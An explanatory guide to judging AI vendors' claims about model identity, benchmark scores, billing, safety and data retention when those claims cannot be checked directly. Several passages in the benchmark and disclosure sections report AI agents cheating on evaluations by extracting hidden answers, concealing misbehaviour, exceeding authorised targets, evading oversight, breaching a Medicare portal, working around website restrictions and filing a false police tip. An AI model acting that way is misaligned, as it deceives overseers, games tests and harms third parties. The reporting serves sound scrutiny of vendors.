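# How to judge AI providers and models when their claims cannot be checked directly

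## What a user buys and what stays hidden

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Most people who use one never have a copy of it. They type into a website or an app, or write software that sends text to an API (application programming interface, an address at which one program takes requests from another), and the model runs on someone else's machine. Several companies may be involved. The developer trains the model. A host runs it on its own machines and sells access. A reseller passes requests on to someone else's model, sometimes choosing among several hosts. Any company that sells access is a vendor, whatever its other roles. OpenAI and Anthropic both develop and host models, while many other hosts run models they didn't develop.

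The customer receives text and a bill. At first, the customer has only the vendor's word for everything else about the service, including which model wrote the text. Customers can test some of the vendor's claims from outside, but checking others requires access to the company's records or machines.

### The path of one request

Take an office manager who pastes a supplier's contract into a contract-reading app and asks when the notice period ends.

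The app puts a system prompt before the manager's question. This prompt contains instructions from the app's maker, usually invisible to the user, about what role the model should play, what it should refuse and how long its answers should be. The app may also add earlier messages, cut the contract to fit a length limit, or attach a list of tools that the model can call, such as a calendar. The software that does all this is called the harness, and it affects the answer too. The app's maker can read and change everything the manager sends and everything that comes back. It also chooses the model and can switch to another at any time with no sign of it on the screen.

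The app may then send the request to a reseller. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes how one such reseller chooses among many hosts. For each request, the company compares the hosts that offer the named model on price, speed, rate limits, failures and whether tool calls come back well formed. It then picks one at random, favouring the better ones, and tries another if that host fails. Two people who ask the same question a minute apart may therefore reach different companies' machines. By default, a request can go to a host that ignores settings it does not support, or to one that stores prompts and may train on them. The app's maker can change both defaults, but the office manager cannot and probably does not know they exist.

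The request arrives at an endpoint, a network address where one vendor offers one named model. A single host may run several endpoints for the same model. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, OpenRouter lists two at the host DeepInfra, one labelled with a lower numerical precision and one labelled "turbo". The host normally sees the whole text, decides which model file to load and what software to run it with, and returns an answer, a count of the text processed and a model name. The host's own server writes that name. The reseller and the app can each log, filter or alter the answer before the manager reads a date on the screen. If the developer is a different company from the host, it may see none of this and cannot vouch for it.

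### What runs on the host's machine

A model consists mostly of weights, a long list of numbers set during training. To answer a question, the host's machine uses those numbers to calculate a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Sampling settings, the best known of which is temperature, control how it picks. At a temperature near zero, the machine almost always picks the most probable token, while at one it picks at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. An honest host can therefore give different answers to the same question, so one odd answer is weak evidence that the host is dishonest.

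Some APIs report log probabilities along with the text. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a natural log probability of about −0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has about −4.6. These figures reveal far more about the model than the chosen word does, so they are valuable for checking it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven vendors in March 2025 and found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for the top 20 candidate tokens, while Anthropic, Mistral, Nebius and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. Vendors can withdraw such features, and several restricted one after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full probabilities.

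Quantization means storing a model's weights at lower precision. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes of memory; at 8 bits they fill 70, and at 4 bits 35. The model then needs fewer chips and often answers faster. The rounding also shifts the model's probabilities a little, and OpenRouter warns customers that this may worsen answers to some prompts.

The last distinction is between closed and open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and serves the model directly or through chosen partners. Anyone with the hardware can download and run an open-weight model. This difference matters more than almost any other for checking, because a tester can compare an endpoint against a trusted copy of an open-weight model. The closest substitute for a closed model is the developer's own API, but a tester who uses it as the reference has to trust the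 developer.

### A model name as a bundle of claims

Because many choices sit behind an endpoint, a provider promises several things when it puts a model's name on one. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent on testing hosted models, writes the promise as C = (m, ν, q, φ, ℰ).

| Part of the claim | Example | What can differ under the same name |
|---|---|---|
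| m, model family | Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights | The 70-billion version answers |
| ν, version | The latest release | An older release is still in service |
| q, precision | 16-bit weights | The host loads an 8-bit or 4-bit copy |
| φ, settings | The temperature in the request | The server ignores it |
| ℰ, API behaviour | The format of tool calls | The server garbles them |

A test can show that an endpoint's behaviour does not match C, but text alone cannot show which part changed or whether anyone changed it on purpose. Wu and colleagues describe several possible causes. An honest host may run the right weights on different software. Another may use lower precision without making that clear. A third may have a pool of machines in which a few deviate badly, so most requests look fine. A hostile host may serve a different model while returning the requested name, or recognise likely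 test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

### Five kinds of claim

Vendors make claims about five things: model identity, quality, safety, data handling and billing. Users can spot some kinds of false claim within an hour but may never discover others.

Identity is the bundle just described. A user would probably notice a swap to a much weaker model, because it would do worse on work that used to go well. A close substitute is harder to notice. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 training samples per version, and the classifiers did about as well as chance. A person reading a few answers a day is unlikely to do better. Asking the model does not help much. Models often gave their family name and developer, but answered correctly about their size or precision less than 5% of the time.

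Quality claims cover accuracy, speed, uptime and benchmark scores. Users notice slowness and outages at once, and they notice some errors. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026), an OpenRouter post on a change in its routing, reports that roughly 8% of tool calls to the models GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 had been failing, and that the figure fell to about 1% when the company moved traffic away from the worst hosts. Anyone running an automated task would notice that difference. But if a vendor advertised 92% accuracy on legal questions and the true figure were 85%, an office manager who asks three questions a week and cannot grade the answers would be unable to tell.

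A safety claim might be that the model refuses to help with weapons, that it resists instructions hidden in a document, or that the company tested it for dangerous abilities before release. Ordinary use seldom tests such claims, and the person harmed when one fails may not be the customer. Each claim also applies to a particular version of the model. Cai and colleagues point out that quantization or further training could unintentionally change a model's safety.

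A user won't notice if a promise about data is false, because the answer reads the same whether the host deleted the text or kept it. The manager's contract may also fall under three sets of terms, and the manager may have accepted only one. OpenAI does not train on data sent to its API unless the customer opts in, but its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses. OpenRouter keeps prompts only if the customer opts in or for certain legal and child-protection duties, except that on some endpoints it or the host may keep them to prevent abuse. Each host that OpenRouter uses has its own retention policy, and OpenRouter says the data-policy labels it shows for hosts reflect its best knowledge and are not a definitive source.

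Most APIs charge by the token, and the user can see the total on the invoice but cannot verify the token count. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that produces "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens. The same text can also be split into more tokens, and the user sees only the text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging by the token gives the provider a financial reason to report a split with more tokens, and proposes charging by the character, which anyone can count. A high count may also be genuine, and the user still pays for the extra tokens. Oliva occasionally saw a host use 30% more tokens than the median on the same tasks, perhaps because of looping, padding or a quirk of its software.

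### Why reputation is weak evidence

The usual solution to these problems is to buy from a company with a good reputation. How much this helps depends on what customers can find out.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how hidden quality can stop trade in used cars. Suppose quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Buyers cannot see x, so every car sells at one price p. Only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. The average car is then worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer. That is less than p at any price, so nobody buys, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

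Like the seller of a good used car, a host that serves a model at full precision has trouble proving its quality to buyers. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits and half that at 8 bits, while Llama 3.1 70B needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits. According to *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026), hosts on routing platforms typically charge a fixed price per token, although cost and quality vary with the task. A host that uses fewer chips can therefore keep the savings as profit, or lower its price to win traffic from resellers that route partly on price. The only quality measure that OpenRouter lists for its default routing is whether tool calls are well formed, so a host may lose few customers if quality drops in other ways.

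A motive is still not evidence that anyone acted on it. Oliva found no measurable harm to tool calls from quantization alone, and more often blames parsers, the software that extracts tool calls from a model's text. OpenRouter sells these hosts' services and so has a reason to judge them leniently, but it has also measured billions of tool calls, and faulty software is an ordinary explanation.

Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences among the remedies for uncertain quality. A brand name gives the seller a reason to maintain quality, because disappointed customers stop buying. This works for cars, whose buyers eventually learn how good they are. It works badly for repairs, medical treatment and other services whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards, which Darby and Karni (1973) called credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*.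 Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, name three ways sellers can exploit this: undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging. In an AI service, these would be using a small model for a hard question, using long, costly reasoning for an easy one, and inflating the token count.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the remedies on 936 students, who traded as buyers and sellers over 16 rounds. Only the seller knew whether a buyer needed the cheap or the expensive version. When sellers were liable for supplying enough quality, the market achieved over 80% of the possible gains from trade, compared with less than 20% without liability. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had little effect. With no rules at all, 27% of sellers still supplied the right quality in every round.

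The participants were students who knew which round would be the last, whereas companies have years of business ahead, and standard theory had predicted that reputation would do little in this set-up. But the buyers learned after each round whether they had received enough, while most API customers never learn that much about a model's numerical precision or whether logs were deleted. Verifiability, a rule that sellers could charge only for the quality they had supplied, had no significant effect in the basic market. Sellers mostly set prices that made it more profitable to supply too little. A customer who confirms which model is running still has to ask whether it is good enough for the job and who bears the loss if it is not.

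A vendor's reputation is evidence about things customers can see, such as speed, uptime and broken tool calls. A large vendor also has more to lose from a leak or a lawsuit than an unknown one. That is some reason to prefer the large vendor, but it is little evidence for any particular claim that customers can't check.

### Four ways to respond

The easiest response is to read the developer's reports on its model, the host's terms, and the reseller's routing defaults. Reading them shows a customer what a vendor has promised and what it has left out, and gives the customer something to enforce, but it cannot show whether the vendor keeps its promises.

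A customer can also rely on an outside checker, such as an auditor or an evaluator with privileged access, who can see more of the service than the customer can. Some services offer hardware attestation, in which the machine produces a signed statement of what code it is running. These are often the only ways to test claims about data handling. The customer then has to judge how reliable the auditor, evaluator or hardware is, and find out how much of the service the check covered.

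Testing a service works best for judging quality, because customers can use the tasks that matter to them. They can also test some claims about which model they are getting, including those made by "shadow APIs", which are unofficial resellers of closed models. Testing reveals almost nothing about what happens to a prompt after the answer arrives.

The remaining option is to run an open-weight model on one's own machines. This removes the host, the reseller and the charge for tokens, but the model may still be unsafe or give wrong answers. The hardware can also be hard to obtain. According to the deployment guide that Wu and colleagues cite, the smallest set-up for the open-weight model Kimi K2, at 8-bit precision and with room for long documents, needs 16 data-centre GPUs.

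## Reading what vendors report about themselves

A developer that releases a model usually publishes two documents about it. The launch post gives headline scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The system card, which is longer, describes how the company tested the model, which dangerous abilities it looked for, what the model did wrong and what safeguards the company added. When a host quotes the developer's scores for an open-weight model, those scores come from the developer's copy, which may run at a different precision from the host's.

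OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released on 3 September 2026, is a typical example. Its opening paragraph gives 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games with no stated rules) and 100% on ExploitBench (cybersecurity). Before relying on numbers like these, a reader should look for six facts and write "not stated" beside any that are missing:

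1. Who ran the test, and who paid for it.
2. Which version of the model took it, at which settings, and whether customers can buy that version.
3. Which harness surrounded the model.
4. How many attempts the model had at each task, and how many runs the company made before choosing one.
5. How many tasks the test contained, and how large the error bars are.
6. Which results the company left out.

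### Small print that changes a score

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra post and found that several scores changed after publication. On FrontierMath, Astra's score stayed the same, but the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Other changes favored Anthropic, with two of its models gaining on a health benchmark. OpenAI said it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimates. A reader should therefore save a dated copy of any table used in a purchasing decision, and check the rivals' columns as carefully as the vendor's own.

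The post also has a disclaimer that scores are "the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, and customers may lower it to save money. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI raised the score on an internal version of ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%, then told Forlini that the higher score came from an effort level that customers could not buy. The benchmark's name can also mislead. The programmer Simon Willison lists Sol at 78.5% on ExploitBench, far above either score on the internal version.

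Willison also notes that Astra solved 99.2% of a set of reverse-engineering tasks "within four attempts". If the attempts are independent, a model with only a 70% chance of success on each attempt could earn that score, because it would fail all four about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). The four-attempt score is useful if software can check each answer and discard the bad ones, but an office manager who asks once about a notice period needs to know the success rate for a single attempt.

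A score's margin of error depends on the number of tasks. OpenAI first gave Astra's hallucination rate (roughly, how often it makes things up) as 4.2%, changed it to 2% the same afternoon, and changed it back by the next evening. The company told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs, which is a lot for a rate of 4.2%. For a score p on n separate tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 4.2%, that is 2.8 points with 200 tasks and 0.6 points with 5,000, so chance could explain the change if the test was small, but probably not if it was large. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of tasks.

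A perfect score should also be checked against the number of trials. OpenAI reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test of how models behave when a task is hard or impossible. If a model never fails in n trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 3% after 100 trials and 0.3% after 1,000.

Grading rules can change a result even more. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured in hours of human work. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did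 not consider any of these a robust measurement.

The easiest way to find omissions is to compare the new model's results table with the old one's. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no Astra result on GDPval, the company's own test of professional work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found that Astra did worse than its predecessor on a benchmark of economically important tasks and on reasoning over long texts. The omission may have an innocent explanation, but someone who wants a model to read long contracts has reason to test how well Astra handles them.

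### One model, two scores thirty points apart

ARC-AGI-3 comes from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs reasoning tests. The model sees a grid, chooses an action, sees what changes, and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who played the same games. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, but only with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it scored 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard harness.

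| Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's own features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

The difference comes mostly from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that in July the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of dropping them (a feature called compaction), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens.

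Memory mattered more than reasoning effort for the first Astra model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted harness and no reasoning effort, compared with 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort. The adapted run also cost slightly less.

People disagree about which figure is fairer. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which makes comparison simple but may disable features that a developer trained its model to use. OpenAI argues that its settings match those in its products. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general API settings that any customer can use but rejects software built around the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different vendors makes comparison less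 equal, and asks testers to report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

A buyer should use the score from the harness most like the one they will have. A company building an agent on OpenAI's recommended API can expect results closer to the adapted score. An app that calls every vendor's model through one plain interface may lose the stored reasoning. The gap between the two scores matters little for a single question about a contract, because there is no earlier reasoning to keep.

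Mixing harnesses can also reverse a ranking. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 on the standard harness, but comparing scores from different harnesses puts GPT-6.2 ahead, 100% to 81.2%. The Next Web admits it made a similar mistake in its launch coverage, where it compared Astra's 99.9% on an adapted harness with Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra's score on the standard harness was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

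### Choosing the best result

A company can raise its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best one. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site converts these votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. A 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the time.

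*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied records of two million of these contests and found that the Arena let a few companies test many unnamed variants privately without having to publish the scores. Between January and March 2025, the paper counted 27 variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs.

Picking the highest-scoring variant inflates the score even when all the variants are equally good, because each measured score is partly luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.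 Real variants differ, so a company can gain more. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The paper's simulations are weaker evidence because the reported gain is about 100 points from ten variants in one passage but about 50 points from twenty in another. Most of the authors also worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclose this interest. But the experiment with two identical copies is simple enough for a rival to repeat.

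Developers have ordinary reasons to compare candidates before a release, and the count of 27 does not show how Meta chose its final model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports a more direct problem for customers: Meta admitted promoting scores from a version that differed from the one it gave developers. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, though Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. A reader can guard against a mismatch between versions by checking that the exact model name on a leaderboard also appears in the vendor's API.

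Reruns raise scores in a similar way. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran any game that scored below 80, using another model or a higher effort setting, and kept the better score. They state this rule, so readers can allow for it, but someone who saw only the final 99% in a table would not know about the reruns.

### When a model has seen the test

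Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies, get into a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a memorized answer to a question it could not otherwise solve. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers collect training text from the web, where people post benchmarks and discuss solutions. A vendor that logs API requests may also store the questions testers send.

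Training on material that only resembles a test can greatly raise a model's score on it. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. When they raised the Arena share from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so a customer whose work is nothing like Arena conversations would have gained almost no benefit from the higher-scoring version.

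The usual defence is to keep questions secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports leading scores only on tasks it has not published. The tasks it uses to test commercial models must still pass through the vendors' APIs, so ARC Prize requires vendors not to retain them. It acknowledges that some tasks may leak anyway, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

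Comparing a model's scores on public and unpublished tasks can reveal a problem, provided the reader knows which set is harder. ARC Prize says the public games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder, so a model should do worse on them. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, scoring 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones, which could mean it had some exposure to the public games. This is weak evidence because there are only 25 public games and ARC Prize tolerates a difference of up to 15 points.

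### Setting a vendor's score beside an independent one

A vendor's figure is comparable with an outside tester's only if both used the same benchmark version, question set, harness and effort level. It is worth asking whether the vendor exaggerated only if the figures still differ by more than the error bars.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score shows why the matching comes first. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, and the live post later gave 99.99%. The change may have an innocent explanation. In ARC Prize's independent table, Astra with the adapted harness scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, two levels lower. OpenAI may have replaced one run with the best of six, as its disclaimer about effort suggests. The table supports the headline number, but it also includes the 62.7% figure that the post's opening paragraph leaves out.

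Independent results have errors too. ARC Prize runs each setting only once. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but 17.5% with low effort, an odd result that a repeat run might change. ARC Prize's practice can also differ from its written rules. Its policy caps a run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the table cost more than $17,000.

Money and access can also weaken a tester's independence. Epoch AI, a research organisation, created FrontierMath from unpublished problems so that models could not have trained on them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Fortune (2025) later reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch AI to keep this quiet until the announcement. The released version of o3 scored lower than OpenAI had implied. ARC Prize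 also accepts donations from AI companies, but it publishes the donors' names and says they get no access to its secret tasks.

A broad independent test helps check a vendor's choice of benchmarks. OpenAI headlined record scores for Astra and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same score as Astra's predecessor and five points below Fable 5.1. Both sets of results can be genuine, since OpenAI chose which benchmarks to headline and Artificial Analysis chose a different mix.

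### What company scorecards measure

Some organisations grade whole companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, scores thirteen developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers prepared the other six, including those for Anthropic and DeepSeek. The average score was 40, a marked fall from the year before. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* says neither shared any information about training data or how it reduces risks. The models in this edition, such as o3 and Claude 4, are now old.

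In its *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, also tries to judge conduct. It gathered public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.

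| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or their answers may have given the experts more to give them credit for. We can't tell from the grades how much each explanation contributed. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, ten of which concern information sharing.

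The problem is worse for an index that scores only disclosure. Suppose one vendor announces that it keeps prompts for five years and trains on them, while another deletes prompts within a day but publishes no policy. The first vendor earns the transparency point, though most customers would prefer what the second does. Disclosure still has value, because nobody outside the second vendor knows that it deletes prompts.

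These scorecards are best for finding documents and spotting gaps. A low mark for risk assessment, for example, is a reason to ask the vendor what tests it ran. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* rightly warns that the safety grades do not certify how any particular model performs. Neither index covers companies that only host or resell other developers' models, such as DeepInfra and OpenRouter.

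### Bad news as evidence

A company has little reason to invent bad news about itself, so an admission is usually easier to believe than a boast. Comparing the company with a rival that has admitted nothing is harder, because the number of incidents a company publishes depends on how many happened, what share it detects and what share of those it reports. A vendor that has 24 incidents, detects three quarters of them and publishes all it detects will report 18. A vendor that has 60 incidents, detects a third of them and publishes a tenth of those will report two.

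By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June. These disclosures show that OpenAI can detect at least some cases and is willing to publish them, but the count cannot show that its agents misbehave more often than those of a company that has published nothing.

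METR makes a stronger version of this argument. In its tests and in incidents that OpenAI shared, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this, because similar monitoring might also catch something worse. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to hide it. With this reasoning, a reader risks counting every result in the company's favour, or every result against it. A reader needs some evidence that could count either way, and how quickly the company discloses misbehaviour is a good candidate.

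OpenAI was slow to report at least one serious incident. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age, reports that one of the company's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Publishing a case months later helps researchers and future customers, but does much less for the organisation whose system the agent entered.

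Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune adds that in July one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. The suspension is a specific change that customers can ask about later, but Anthropic's judgement of the impact deserves less weight than the account of someone affected.

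The timing of an admission matters too. OpenAI wrote in its launch post for Astra that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. This admission appeared in an advertisement for Sol's replacement, next to Astra's 0%. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI also conceded that Astra itself still sometimes tries to evade human oversight. OpenAI had more to lose from that admission because it concerned the new model.

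Vendors who disclose more can look worse and lose customers to vendors who keep quiet. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that large developers tended to score in the middle, and suggests that they want to avoid the bottom but have little incentive to be very open. Customers add to the problem when they judge vendors only by the number of incidents reported. It is better to treat a silent vendor's record as unknown and ask it, in writing, how it detects incidents, how soon it tells the people affected and when it last had to do so. A refusal to answer is a fair reason to mark the vendor down.

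The incidents can still be harmful even though the vendor reported them candidly. A company that plans to let an agent act on its own systems should read the 19 cases as things that could happen there, and restrict the agent's access accordingly. Most of the cases matter much less to an office manager whose contract app can only return text.

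## Checking promises about data: contracts, certificates and their limits

Vendors usually make some mix of four promises about the text a customer sends: they will not train models on it, they will delete it after a set period (often 30 days), they will not store it at all (called zero data retention), and only a few employees will be able to read it.

Customers can sometimes detect a broken promise not to train on their data, but they can't confirm that the promise was kept. To test it, a customer puts a made-up sentence in a prompt, shares it nowhere else, and checks whether later models can complete it. If one can, somebody probably trained on the prompt. If none can, the customer has learned little, because models seldom memorise a sentence that appears only once in their training data, and the vendor may still train on the text next year.

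A model's answers don't show whether the vendor is keeping the other three promises, so evidence has to come from documents or from people with access to the vendor's records. In a few services, it can also come from secure enclaves, which are areas of hardware that the machine's operator should be unable to read.

### What the terms promise

A company may make different promises for different plans. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) sets out the company's retention rules that year and which customers a court order affected.

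| Service | Who controls retention | When OpenAI deletes | Did the 2025 order apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | The user | Within 30 days of the user deleting a chat | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user | Within 30 days of the user deleting a chat | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The workspace's administrators | Within 30 days of deletion | No |
| API | The customer, in part | Logs go after 30 days | Yes |
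| API with zero data retention | Nobody needs to | OpenAI stores nothing | No |

For ChatGPT, the 30 days start when someone deletes the chat, so a conversation that nobody deletes can remain stored for years. By default, OpenAI did not train on data from the API or its business plans. Consumers had a setting that controlled whether it trained on their chats.

Anthropic made a similar distinction in the consumer terms it announced in August 2025. People on its Free, Pro and Max plans could choose whether the company trained on their chats. If they agreed, Anthropic could keep the chats for up to five years; otherwise its 30-day limit applied. The change did not affect business plans or the API. Under Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini API, the company could use text from the free service to improve its products, and human reviewers could read some of it, but it did not use text from the paid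 service to improve products.

These terms can change, so a buyer should save a dated copy of the current ones for its exact plan. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal account is covered by the consumer terms, even if the employer pays for a business plan with better terms.

### What can override a promise

Nearly every deletion promise has an exception for legal duties. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the judge wanted to learn whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. When users of the affected services deleted a chat, it disappeared from their screens, but OpenAI had to keep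 a copy.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve ChatGPT data ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement with the news outlets. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* notes that there were exceptions. OpenAI still had to preserve the output of certain accounts, and it kept a limited set of data from April to September 2025. So a user in Ohio who deleted a chat that June can't assume it is gone. If the chat came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, OpenAI did not have to go on keeping it. The company wrote in October 2025 that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored data, but users can't check this.

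OpenAI kept to its terms, which made an exception for legal requirements. The court's preservation order did not affect customers on Enterprise or Edu plans, which the court excluded, or those with zero data retention, who had no stored data to preserve. Zero retention also protects data from thieves and the vendor's future owners, provided the vendor really stores nothing.

Vendors also look for misuse. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic found an Iran-linked user gathering targeting recommendations against US naval forces, banned the account and shared intelligence with government authorities. Few customers would object to that, but to find such a case, a company must have some way of examining what users send.

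A sale of the company is a bigger threat to stored text. Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters, went into bankruptcy in October 2026. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office's finding that the chatbot told users who asked about privacy, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay," although the privacy policy allowed the company to transfer personal data if someone bought it. The company had updated that policy on 1 July, while looking for a buyer. A model's answer about its owner's data practices is generated text and deserves no more trust than its answer about its own size.

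The policy also said "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," which would have reassured a careful reader. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that 42 attorneys general cited this sentence when they opposed the sale. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the number of US accounts at more than 21 million, including over 2.1 million registered to minors.

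In mid-November Character.AI agreed to sell its platform for $10 million to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm set up days earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that Character.AI's promises in the contract about users' consent expired when the sale closed. The contract also called for a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent.

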